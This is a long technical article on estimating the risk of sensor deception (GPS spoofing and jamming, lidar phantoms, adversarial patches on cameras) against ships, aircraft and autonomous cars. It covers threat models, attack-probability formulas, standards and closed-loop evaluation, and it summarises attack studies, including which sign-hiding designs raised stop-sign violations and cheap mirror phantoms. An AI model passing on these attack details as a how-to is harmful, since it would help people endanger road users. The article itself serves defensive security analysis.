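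Jamming and spoofing leave different evidence. Aircraft broadcast their position along with a code for how reliable it is. Felux and colleagues detect jamming when many flights in an area report a low code. To detect spoofing, they look for sudden jumps, impossible speeds and inconsistent altitudes, and keep only the false positions that several aircraft share. In ship data, jamming leaves gaps in a ship's track, whereas spoofing produces a continuous track in the wrong place. Hunt cites an International Air Transport Association figure that satellite signal loss on aircraft rose 220% between 2021 and 2024. Because it counts signal loss, this figure is better evidence of jamming than of spoofing.

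The counts are useful for checking the duration field. The episodes that Raymaker and colleagues recorded all lasted at least half an hour. Of these, 71% lasted less than an hour and 92% less than four hours, but 68 episodes lasted more than a day. Lloyd's List Intelligence gives three to four hours as typical in the Gulf. The four and a half hours in the cargo ship example is therefore consistent with what ships have experienced, although it would not cover the longest episodes.

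The effects can outlast the false signal. Felux and colleagues examined 397 flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea in the summer of 2024 on their way from Europe to America. As they entered oceanic airspace, 10% were still reporting severely reduced navigation performance. Some aircraft equipment apparently cannot recover without a restart. The duration field should therefore cover the time until the sensor has recovered, not just until the vehicle leaves the spoofed area.

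Aircraft data also help to estimate how far spoofing reaches. Felux and colleagues fitted a circle to the last correct positions of aircraft before spoofing from Kaliningrad affected them, and its radius was 220 kilometres. The aircraft were flying at 35,000 to 40,000 feet. For a transmitter on a 10-metre mast and an aircraft at 35,000 feet, the line-of-sight formula gives about 440 kilometres, so the actual reach was about half the geometric limit. For a ship with an antenna 30 metres high, the formula gives only 36 kilometres, so a transmitter that disrupts flights across several countries may be out of range of most ships in the same region.

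### Confirmed and suspected causes

A ship broadcasts the position its receiver calculated, not the signal the receiver picked up. Raymaker and colleagues can therefore show that positions were false and rule out many innocent explanations, but they cannot locate a transmitter or name its operator. The affected ships in a typical zone sailed under 30 different flags, so it is unlikely that their owners all agreed to falsify their positions. Of the 31 zones, 13 matched spoofing that others had documented independently.

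For individual accidents, the evidence is often weaker. Georgia Tech (2026) attributes the grounding of the MSC Antonia to the ship's false track, which it says confused the navigators. This is plausible, but the track alone doesn't show what the crew saw or decided. It is less certain that interference contributed to the June 2025 collision between the tankers Adalynn and Front Eagle. Hunt reports that experts thought it was a factor, but Front Eagle's operator called the collision a "navigational" incident. An aircraft carrying the European Commission president lost GPS on its way into Bulgaria in September 2025, but it was unclear whether anyone had jammed the signal deliberately, and Russia denied involvement.

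A change in the spoofing pattern sometimes supports attributing the spoofing to a particular source. Ukrainian forces destroyed an oil platform in the Black Sea in August 2024, and a Ukrainian spokesperson said that the platform had held a GPS spoofer. Felux and colleagues found that the pattern in the area then changed and that spoofing affected fewer aircraft per day. Spoofing continued from other places, so the platform cannot have been the only source.

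An assessor can include an attack in a threat model without knowing who was responsible, as long as the false readings occurred and the vehicle could receive them. Accidents with only a suspected cause are a problem when the assessor uses them to estimate how often an attack ends in harm, because a grounding that had another cause would inflate the estimate.

### How a threat model goes wrong

A threat model that lists only published attacks will probably be too narrow. Before Yahia and colleagues' work, most published ways to add a false object to lidar data required lasers or specially made objects, so an assessor who relied on those papers could have concluded that the attack needed expensive equipment and a skilled operator. Zhang and colleagues listed 12 further attacks that researchers had barely explored, and tried three in software on recorded drives. In one, they changed a car's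 label to "motorcycle" for half a second, and the tracking software dropped the car along with its history. In another, a one-second delay in the lidar data made the system miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. These are single demonstrations without a moving vehicle, but neither required the attacker to hide anything from a sensor.

The survey also leaves out vehicle-to-vehicle messages and driving systems built around a single large neural network. If such a system can read text in a camera image, the threat model may need an entry for misleading words placed in the scene. For a military drone, the threat model should include decoys, which deceive the system without tampering with its sensors.

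It is better to describe what happens to the readings, whatever method the attacker uses. "A false object up to the size of a car, anywhere within 20 metres, for up to five seconds" covers mirrors, lasers and unpublished methods. But it also covers some false objects that no known method could produce, so the calculated harm may be higher than any real attacker could cause.

If the assessor assumes too powerful an adversary, the analysis may put no limit on the harm. If the cargo ship's adversary could set the GPS, compass, speed log and radar to any values, it could supply exactly the readings of a ship safely following the planned route. Every residual would look normal however far the real ship had strayed, and no detector based on those sensors could reveal the attack. To restore a limit, the assessor has to identify something the adversary cannot change freely. For example, if the compass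 were truthful and the adversary could alter the speed log by at most 0.2 metres per second, the GPS error could grow at only about that rate without the GPS disagreeing with the compass and speed log. Ignoring currents and noise, the error could reach about 3.2 kilometres over four and a half hours. That is still too much for many coasts, but the assessor can compare it with the alert limit.

The restriction has to be true, however. It would be wrong to assume that an attacker cannot reach the speed log just because the calculation fails otherwise. If an attacker can reach every sensor, the analyst cannot use the ship's sensors to establish a limit on the risk.

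Even an accurate threat model can soon go out of date. Spoofing from Kaliningrad began affecting aircraft in late November 2024 and was reaching 150 flights a day by 30 December. Polish researchers have found that interference in the area shifted from spoofing to jamming, according to heise online's *Study*. A ship prepared only for false positions might then receive no position at all. In the Strait of Hormuz, by contrast, Raymaker and colleagues detected persistent spoofing more than a year before the 2026 war, so an assessor who checked the tracking data could have included it well in advance. A threat model should therefore be dated, and the operator should review it whenever the route, sensors or software change, or when a conflict begins within range of the route.

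## Estimating how likely an attack is, or doing without the estimate

A threat model states which attacks an adversary could carry out, but not how often anyone will. Many risk assessments add that figure through the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. If someone attacks a delivery drone on 1 flight in 1,000, half the attacks succeed and each success costs $20,000, the risk is 0.001 × 0.5 × 20,000, or $10 per flight.

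The formula works well for natural hazards. For a flood, river records supply the threat, engineering models of the levees supply the vulnerability, and property data supply the consequence. Even then, an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10 is not unusual, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The same review concludes that multiplying the three factors is not an adequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism. Unlike a rising river, an attacker may strike because a defence is weak, so the factors depend on each other.

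Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, adds that the formula ignores correlations between its factors and cannot show how best to divide a defence budget. Suppose a car's cross-check between sensors is off on half its trips, and an attack succeeds only on those trips. The average vulnerability is 50%. An attacker who can tell when the check is off, and strikes only then, succeeds every time, so the true risk is twice what the formula gives.

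### When attackers respond to the defence

In a hypothetical fleet of autonomous cars, attackers strike on 1% of trips. On 0.9% of trips they falsify satellite navigation, with an average loss of 8, and on 0.1% they deceive the camera, with an average loss of 10. (The unit could be thousands of dollars.) The expected loss per trip is

0.009 × 8 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.082

Navigation accounts for almost nine-tenths of the expected loss, so the operator hardens it until attacks on it do no harm. If attacks on the camera continue at the old rate, the expected loss falls to 0.010. But if everyone who used to attack navigation switches to the camera, the expected loss rises to 0.01 × 10, or 0.10, which is 22% higher than before the operator paid for the hardening.

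The product formula has no term for s, the fraction of navigation attackers who switch. If only some of them switch, the loss is 0.010 + 0.09 × s. At s = 0.8 this equals the original loss of 0.082, so the hardening reduces the loss only if fewer than 80% of them switch.

Brown and Cox describe two extreme cases in which the attacker reads the defender's risk assessment. In the first, the attacker avoids the attacks ranked most likely, expecting the defender to be ready for them, and the least likely, expecting them to fail. The ranking is then wrong because the attacks it ranked most likely don't happen. In the second, the attacker has no idea what will work and tries whatever the defender rates as most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking comes true. Keeping the assessment secret would prevent both problems, but it can still be wrong if the attacker knows more than the defender.

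Past success rates can mislead for the same reason. In an invented record of some 2,100 attacks from Brown and Cox, type A attacks succeeded more often overall (46%, against 11% for type B), but both skilled and ordinary attackers did about twice as well with B. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% and 10%. A had the higher overall rate because skilled attackers mostly chose it, while ordinary attackers mostly chose B. If defenders respond to that rate by strengthening the defence against A, and attackers move to B, the success rate within each group will roughly double.

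Even the probability that an attack succeeds depends on how patient the attacker is. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely, and the attacker can see each day's value. An attacker who strikes as soon as it exceeds 50% will succeed 75% of the time and wait two days on average. Against the same system, an attacker who waits until it exceeds 90% will succeed 95% of the time and wait ten days on average.

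### How well experts predict attacks

Ezell, who defends the product formula, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. They also cite an evaluation of a US system for forecasting crises. Simple models that mostly repeated the previous period's values came close to the system's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision, but they missed every new outbreak and every end of a conflict.

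Forecasts of interference can fail in the same way. An Inside GNSS article, apparently from around 2018, said that spoofing aimed at other targets had minimal potential to affect aviation, because a false signal normally works against only one target. The 2024 flight counts showed that this was wrong.

Ezell's objection has some force when analysts have good information about a particular adversary, such as a state that operates transmitters along a known coast. It has much less when the adversary is a stranger who might put a mirror beside a road. The product formula still suits broadcast interference, which behaves more like severe weather than an opponent.

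As a compromise, the Department of Homeland Security cut the weight of threat in the score for some of its grants from 0.20 to 0.10, so that priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers. The lower weight limits the damage from a bad estimate, but the estimate still does not account for changes in the defence.

### Rating how feasible an attack is

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is the main cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. It bases risk on an attack's impact and its feasibility, meaning how easy the attack is to carry out, and does not use the probability of attack. The assessor rates feasibility from very low to high and impact from negligible to severe, then combines them into a risk value from 1 to 5.

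The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility but does not prescribe one. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares them. The most detailed method adds up points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
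| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Three assessors might score the same false navigation signal against a car as follows.

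| Factor | Attacker develops the method alone | Attacker also needs confidential design data | Attacker follows a published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 18 (medium) | 25 (very low) | 12 (high) |

The car is the same in each column. Only the assumptions about the attacker differ.

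*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compared two attacks on a simulated lane-keeping system. They did similar harm and were about equally hard to detect, but only one required inside knowledge of the vehicle's design and its detector. The other scored 13 points lower, and because a lower score means an easier attack, its feasibility was rated high instead of low. An assessor who knew only about the attack requiring inside knowledge would have underrated the danger.

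Breier and Hou find a similar difference for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car's check on its own software. They rate its feasibility as very low for the first team to try it and high for someone who later copies the method on their own car, which raises the risk value for a major impact from 1 to 4. They recommend assuming the attacker is copying a known method, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade. That seems right for sensor deception too, since a published demonstration saves the next attacker most of the work.

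The simplest of the three methods is to rate an attack only by its route. An attack over a network is rated high and one that needs physical access is rated very low, whatever the car's design. An attack with a roadside mirror does not fit this scale, because the attacker neither connects to the car nor touches it. An assessor who classed it as physical would give the lowest rating to an attack that Yahia and colleagues carried out with about $60 of mirrors.

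Feasibility ratings also don't account for how easily an attack can be detected. Ud din and Ahmed found that the standard's calculation gave the same maximum risk value to their hard-to-detect attack and to four cruder ones. The alarm rate during their attack was below 2.4% on every detector they tried, compared with 66% to 100% for conventional attacks. They propose a risk value that includes the detectors' measured response.

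Despite these problems, a feasibility rating is useful for deciding what to fix first. An assessor can argue about each factor separately and does not have to guess anyone's intentions. But "high" is not a frequency, so an assessor cannot add it to an integrity risk of 2 in 10 million per approach.

In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) reviewed 56 papers on physical attacks against vehicle perception and scored eight types of attack by how likely someone is to use them in real life, based on factors such as cost, stealth and ease of setup. One laser attack, for example, works well in experiments, but its equipment costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. The three highest-ranked types were printed pictures of cars or pedestrians, patches stuck on objects, and camouflage coatings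 that cover a whole object. The scores are based on properties of the attacks, not counts of real ones, and the review covers papers only up to 2023, before the mirror experiments. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to what an opportunist might try, but a poor basis for leaving an attack out of the threat model.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis, which Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks proposed in 2009, estimates the probability of attack from a model of the attacker's decision. The defender writes down what the attacker would gain and lose from each option, with a range for anything uncertain. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times and records the attacker's best option each time. If attacking the camera is the best option in 30% of the draws, the estimated probability of that attack is 30%. The defender repeats this for every defence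 under consideration and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

In the fleet example, suppose the attackers gain whatever the operator loses. For those who currently attack navigation, a false signal costs 1, and deceiving the camera costs between 5 and 15, with every value equally likely. At first, attacking navigation is worth 8 − 1 = 7 to them and attacking the camera at most 10 − 5 = 5, so they all choose navigation. Once the operator hardens navigation, they can only attack the camera, which is worthwhile if it costs less than 10. Half of them switch and half give up. The expected loss is then 0.010 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.055, so the hardening saves 0.027 per trip instead of the 0.072 calculated with the product formula.

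This method lets the attack probability change with the defence and exposes the assumptions to criticism, but those assumptions are still guesses. If deceiving the camera really costs between 4 and 10, all attackers will switch and the loss will be 0.10. Brown and Cox's objection also applies, since a defender who has never heard of a cheap method will set the cost range too high.

A leader-follower (Stackelberg) game assumes that the attacker sees the defence and makes the best possible response. The defender works out that response for each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the smallest loss. Cox recommends models of this kind.

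In such games, the best defence is often random. Suppose each car can run one thorough check per trip, on either navigation or the camera, and the check makes an attack on that sensor harmless. If the car checks navigation on a randomly chosen fraction q of trips, an attack on navigation causes an average loss of 8 × (1 − q), and an attack on the camera, which goes unchecked on those trips, causes 10 × q. These are equal when q is 4/9, or about 44%. The average loss per attack is then about 4.4 whichever sensor the attacker picks, even if the attacker knows q, because they don't know which check will run on a given trip.

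| Check | Expected loss if attackers keep to their old targets | Expected loss if attackers choose the worst target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| Always navigation | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Always camera | 0.072 | 0.080 |
| Random, 44% navigation | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The best value of q does not depend on how often attacks occur, so the operator does not need to estimate that frequency. But the game assumes an opponent who wants to cause the greatest possible loss. If the attackers do not adapt, the operator loses 0.034 more per trip with the random check than by always checking navigation. The random check protects against attackers who switch, so whether it justifies the extra loss depends on whether the attackers are watching.

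On the road, the order of moves can reverse, so that the false information comes first and the vehicle responds to it. Comandur, Vechalapu and colleagues (2024) study a chase past a moving obstacle in *Desensitization and Deception in Differential Games with Asymmetric Information*. The fleeing player knows the obstacle's true speed, but the pursuer knows only its nominal speed. By predicting how the pursuer will react, the fleeing player can lead him toward the obstacle. The pursuer can defend himself by choosing paths on which a wrong assumption about the speed would matter less. Nobody falsifies a sensor in this game, but a vehicle that suspects its sensors could use the same defence.

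### Assuming that an attack is under way

An assessor can also leave out the probability of attack and calculate the conditional risk, which is the risk given that an attack is under way. Bhatti and Humphreys did this for ships by setting the probability of attack to one. Inside GNSS recommends a similar approach for aviation security, where assessors can replace the probability of an event with its feasibility. The argument is that somebody will eventually try an attack that is easy and has severe effects.

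Conditional risk depends only on the system and the threat model, so attackers cannot change it by changing their plans. Engineers can also test it by trying the attacks. In the fleet example, the conditional loss is 8 for navigation and 10 for the camera. Hardening navigation leaves the larger loss at 10, so the operator can see that the camera is still a risk without predicting which attackers will switch to it. Inside GNSS makes the same point with a house that has a double-bolted steel front door and an open back door.

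Conditional risk alone cannot show whether a defence is worth its cost. Inside GNSS points out that a bulletproof vest would make many everyday situations safer, yet most people do without one because they think the danger is small. A fleet operator that treated every possible attack as certain would spend money on defences that it needed for basic safety equipment such as brakes.

Instead of estimating how likely an attack is, an analyst can calculate how often attacks would have to occur before the system became unacceptable. Suppose an operator will accept one harmful event from deception per million hours, and a tenth of attacks cause harm. The operator can then tolerate at most one attack per 100,000 hours. Judging whether the real rate exceeds that limit is much easier than estimating the rate. For a ship in the Gulf in early March 2026, the rate was plainly above the limit, and a more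 precise estimate would not have changed the decision.

### The worst case over a set of probabilities

If the assessor can narrow down the probabilities but not settle on one set of values, Brown and Cox recommend keeping all the plausible sets and choosing the defence whose highest expected loss across those sets is lowest. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and a successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 deaths at one target or to 200,000 at both. The attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work. The table gives the expected deaths, in thousands, calculated from their figures.

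| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns about both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy at A | 600 | 612 | 450 | 612 |
| Heavy at B | 60 | 180 | 342 | 342 |
| Light at both | 120 | 144 | 144 | 144 |

An attacker who did no research would choose B, so a conventional analysis assigns the whole budget to defending B. That is the best choice if the attacker learns nothing. Defending both lightly is better in the other two cases and has by far the lowest worst case.

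For an autonomous system, the assessor often has good data about normal operation and almost none about attacks. A simple set of probabilities fits this situation. Suppose that a fraction e of operating hours involves an attack and the rest are normal. Then

expected loss = (1 − e) × normal loss + e × average loss under attack

The average loss under attack depends on which attacks the adversary chooses, and the assessor does not know that. But an average cannot be larger than the largest value in it, and it reaches that value if the adversary always uses the most harmful attack in the threat model. So

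worst expected loss = (1 − e) × normal loss + e × largest loss under attack

Statisticians call this a contamination model, because a small share of the cases comes from an unknown source. If the assessor knows only an upper limit for e, using that limit in the formula gives an upper limit for the result, since the result rises with e whenever attacks do more harm than normal operation.

Suppose normal operation causes harm in 1 hour in a million, attacks occur in 1 hour in 10,000, and the most harmful attack causes harm a tenth of the time. Normal operation then contributes 0.9999 × 1, or almost exactly 1, harmful event per million hours, and attacks contribute 0.0001 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 10. Rare attacks therefore add about ten times as much risk as normal operation.

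Making every component ten times more reliable would reduce the total only from 11 to 10.1, while halving the harm done by the worst attack would reduce it to 6. Attacks would have to be ten times rarer, or the worst one would have to cause harm only 1% of the time, for deception to add no more to the total than normal operation does.

The "tenth of the time" has to describe the most harmful attack that the threat model allows, not the average of the attacks the engineers happened to test. Only chance, such as whether another car is in the way, should be left to decide the outcome. If the assessor has no evidence that the worst attack ever fails, the figure should be 1, and the total rises to 101 per million hours.

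The limit on e must also hold after attackers have seen the defence. Because there is no reliable count of targeted attacks, showing the result for several attack rates is more honest than choosing one. With the figures above, attacks during 1 hour in every million would add 0.1 harmful events per million hours, while attacks during 1 hour in every 100 would add 1,000. If the decision is the same across that range, it does not depend on the estimate of the attack rate.

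The tail average from the voyage table is also a worst case over a set of probabilities. Averaging the worst 5% of voyages gives the same answer as letting an opponent multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 20. The opponent would raise the probability of a scrape from 4% to 80% and of a grounding from 1% to 20%. An attacker who can ground the ship at will can raise the probability of a grounding far above 20%. The contamination formula is safer here because it limits how often the attacker can act but allows any outcome when they do.

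### What standards and law require

Road-vehicle standards treat the same sensor error differently depending on its cause. ISO 26262 covers faults, while ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and hazards caused by design limits, such as a camera's poor performance in low sun. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. If a lidar reports a phantom car because of a reflection in a shop window, ISO 21448 applies. If somebody puts up a mirror to produce the same phantom, ISO/SAE 21434 applies, provided the assessor counts the accuracy of the lidar data as something to protect. The car may brake identically in both cases, so one test of its response can serve both standards. Engineers can measure how often shop windows cause phantoms by driving around, but they can't measure the frequency of attacks that way.

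ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard for electronic systems in series-production road vehicles whose development or modification began after the standard was published in August 2021. It excludes prototypes and systems outside the vehicle, such as servers. It takes the perspective of a single item, meaning the components that perform one function of the vehicle. An assessor who treats navigation and the camera as separate items could lower the risk value of one without noticing that attackers will move to the other. The standard also allows assessors to consider the vehicle as a whole, and they should do so for sensor deception.

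UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it. Breier and Hou explain that a manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle to get type approval, the official permission to sell a model. The regulation applies mainly to cars, vans, buses and trucks. Its Annex 5 lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, including false satellite navigation messages. The regulation sets no numerical limit on risk. Manufacturers commonly use the standard ISO/SAE 21434 to comply with it. Neither the regulation nor the standard covers ships, aircraft or drones.

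Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which would cover a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign. The article does not require an estimate of how likely an attack is.

Article 15 does not directly bind makers of cars, civil drones and marine equipment, because Article 2 of the Act leaves these products largely to the EU's existing product laws. The European Commission must still take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 15 can apply directly to other systems, such as AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027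 for systems that the Act lists by use, including traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

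## Finding out which false readings lead to harm

To use the worst-case formula, an assessor has to know how much harm the most damaging attack in the threat model would do. The assessor must therefore trace false readings through the whole system to find which ones make the vehicle do something dangerous. Most errors do not have this effect. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) put random errors into the processors and software of two industrial driving systems, and none led to a safety hazard in 5,000 trials over several weeks.

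False readings often cause no harm, partly because these systems recompute their commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a momentary error rarely lasts long enough to affect the brakes or steering. Filters and controllers smooth out much of the remaining error, and in many scenes there is nothing nearby to hit. These protections are weaker against an attacker, who can repeat an error and wait for a scene where it could cause harm.

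### How tracking and prediction change an error

A driving system's tracker links detections of the same object from one camera image to the next, so the system does not act on each image separately. With the settings of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the tracker starts a track after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. If the detector misses a tracked pedestrian in five images in a row, the planner still treats the pedestrian as present.

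Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that attacks that only blind the detector need a success rate above 98% to affect tracking, which no attack had achieved at the time. They also found an attack that exploits the tracker. If an object's detected position shifts consistently over a few images, the tracker can treat the shift as real movement and predict that it will continue. On recorded drives, this attack worked nearly every time with an average of three altered images, while the blinding attacks worked at most 25% of the time.

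Motion prediction can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues note that creating a lidar phantom within 5 metres of a modern car is difficult, but a moving phantom further away could lead the prediction software to forecast a collision, and the car would brake hard. In a test on recorded data, they found that an error of less than a metre in the car's own position could make another vehicle appear about to accelerate toward it.

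Other design details can stop an attack. Apollo uses its neural-network predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings, and may not predict the motion of a parked car at all. An attack that works when the predictor is tested by itself might therefore have no effect on the complete system. Zhang and colleagues also find that errors such as a misread sign or a delayed detection cause harm only in particular scenes. Missing a stop sign, for example, is much more dangerous when another car is crossing.

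### Closed-loop evaluation

In an open-loop test, an engineer feeds recorded sensor data to the system and measures how far its output changes. The recording is fixed, so if the system brakes, the next image still shows the car moving at its old speed. In a closed-loop test, the system's commands move a real or simulated vehicle, which changes what the sensors detect next. The test can show whether an error grows, as it did on the yacht in 2013, or shrinks.

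*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used a closed-loop test to check whether patches that hide stop signs from a detector would make a car run the signs.

| Step | What Wang, Luo and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Had a simulated car approach a roadside stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph on a sunny day |
| Injected error | Filmed real printed signs from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often each detector missed them at each distance, and deleted detections in the simulator at the same rate |
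| System response | Let a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers react |
| Outcome | Counted how often the car passed the stop line in ten runs |

The second step uses a perception error model, which reproduces a perception system's mistakes without simulating the sensor or running the detector, so many trials can be run quickly.

Averaged over the whole approach, the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of images, depending on the attack and detector. But the car never ran the sign in any setting where it stopped reliably without an attack, because the attacks generally worked best at long range, where the car did not yet need to brake. Stopping distance is v² / 2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90% of images taken 15 to 20 metres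 away, so the tracker had found it in time for the car to stop.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car has to decide whether to brake. Against one detector, the share of images in which the detector missed the sign rose only from 41% to 62%, but violations at 35 mph rose from none to ten out of ten. Across the attacks and speeds they compared, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points.

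Even the original attack could succeed if the car braked more gently. At 35 mph, it caused no violations when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, but when the car braked at 3.4, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The gentler braking increases the stopping distance from 20 metres to 36, so the car must recognise the sign from farther away, where the attack works better.

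These results do not show that driving systems generally stay safe despite detection errors. In the same simulator, a published pattern, printed unchanged on a pedestrian's T-shirt, led to collisions with that pedestrian in about 47% of runs. Ten runs without a violation are weak evidence, since they rule out only violation rates above 26% at 95% confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues also deleted each detection independently, whereas real misses probably come in longer runs, which make a tracker more likely to lose the object.

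### What to measure

An assessor should first run every scenario without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested driving systems that produce a chain of reasoning along with a planned path. One of them often left the road even without an attack, which made it hard to isolate the attack's effect on that outcome. Some attacks appeared to reduce one kind of incident because they pushed an already unstable car into a different kind of incident.

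The type of failure also matters. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how much of its route the car completes, and separately counts collisions, departures from the road and cases where the car gets stuck. The separate counts distinguish an attack that freezes a car halfway along its route from one that steers it off the road at the same point. *AD²* (2026) instead combines route completion and traffic violations into one driving score. This is convenient for comparing attacks, but an assessor assigning a loss to each outcome also needs the separate counts. *AD²* also varied how often the attack altered the camera images, a useful way to test the duration and continuity entries in a threat model.

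Counting only collisions misses close calls. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested cars that share their detections with each other. False shared data made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane. In 4 of 10 simulated cases, the approaching car braked late, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, the car was still moving at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 seconds, or about 60 centimetres, from a collision.

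### Tests on production cars

Simulation results depend on how closely the simulated system matches a real one. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from leading US brands. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they used patterns designed against publicly available detectors. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the other two worked reliably, including one that had succeeded less than 20% of the time in the original paper.

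The low overall rate may be due to these cars keeping a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. This makes real signs harder to hide but fake signs more effective, because an attacker must hide a real sign every time the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time on each chance will hide it throughout only 12% of the time. A fake sign that works 10% of the time on each chance will appear at least once 88% of the time.

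When Wang, Xie and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the detector's internals. These figures measure whether the car registers the sign, not how it then drives. An attacker who bought the same model and tuned a pattern on it might do better than the 6.7% in the road tests.

### A risk function for perception errors

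Simulating every error in every situation would take too long. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculate in advance how much each error matters. Their risk function is

ρ(s, ε) = tail average of the total future loss if the system makes error ε in state s

The state s describes the situation, such as the relative height of two aircraft and the time until they meet. The system keeps running after the error, and its later errors come from a probability model. A setting α determines how cautious the calculation is. The calculation gives the ordinary average loss when α is 0 and the loss from the worst sequence of errors in the model when α is 1.

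For example, suppose an aircraft has three camera images left in which to detect another aircraft in time to avoid it, and its detector misses 60% of the time. If it misses in the first image, the chance of a collision is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If it has already missed in the first two, a miss in the third makes a collision certain, so that miss is almost three times as dangerous as one in the first image.

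The direction of an error can matter as much as its timing. In a simpler test, Corso and colleagues had a controller balance a pole using camera images. If the pole leans by 0.2 radians, a report of 0.4 and a report of 0 are wrong by the same amount. The controller still pushes the pole back toward upright when the system reports 0.4, but when the system reports 0, the controller does nothing and the pole keeps falling.

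For their main test, they simulated a camera system that detects other aircraft and directs its own aircraft to climb or descend. They retrained its detector with a penalty for risky errors, and with more images of situations where there was just enough time to avoid a collision. They then ran 1,000 encounters in which the aircraft would have come within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically if neither had acted. The retrained system had 37% fewer of these near-collisions than the original. The proportion of aircraft it detected in a general set of test images rose only from 38% to 39%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no improvement.

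The errors in this test came from the detector's normal performance, not from an adversary. In the three-image example, random misses lead to a collision 22% of the time. An attacker who can hide the other aircraft in one image raises this to 36%. Hiding it in two images raises it to 60%, and hiding it in all three raises it to 100%. To cover deception, the assessor has to replace the average over later errors with the maximum over the errors that the threat model allows.

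Setting α to 1 does not do this, because it covers only errors already in the probability model. Corso and colleagues left out phantom aircraft because, in their setting, these reduce efficiency without adding to the risk of a collision. But an attacker could use a phantom to make an aircraft climb into the path of a real one. The researchers' method also assumes that errors depend only on the current state, so it does not suit a perception system that filters data over time. The 37% reduction is weak evidence of resistance to deception, because a detector that misses fewer aircraft by accident may be just as easy to deceive.

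### Searching for failures

If a system gets through n random trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%, since a system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. This limit applies only when conditions arise as they did in the trials, so it doesn't limit how often someone who searches for the failing case will succeed. Suppose a phantom car causes a crash only if it appears at one moment out of 10,000. Then 3,000 random trials would miss that moment 74% of the time, but an attacker who found it could cause a crash on every attempt.

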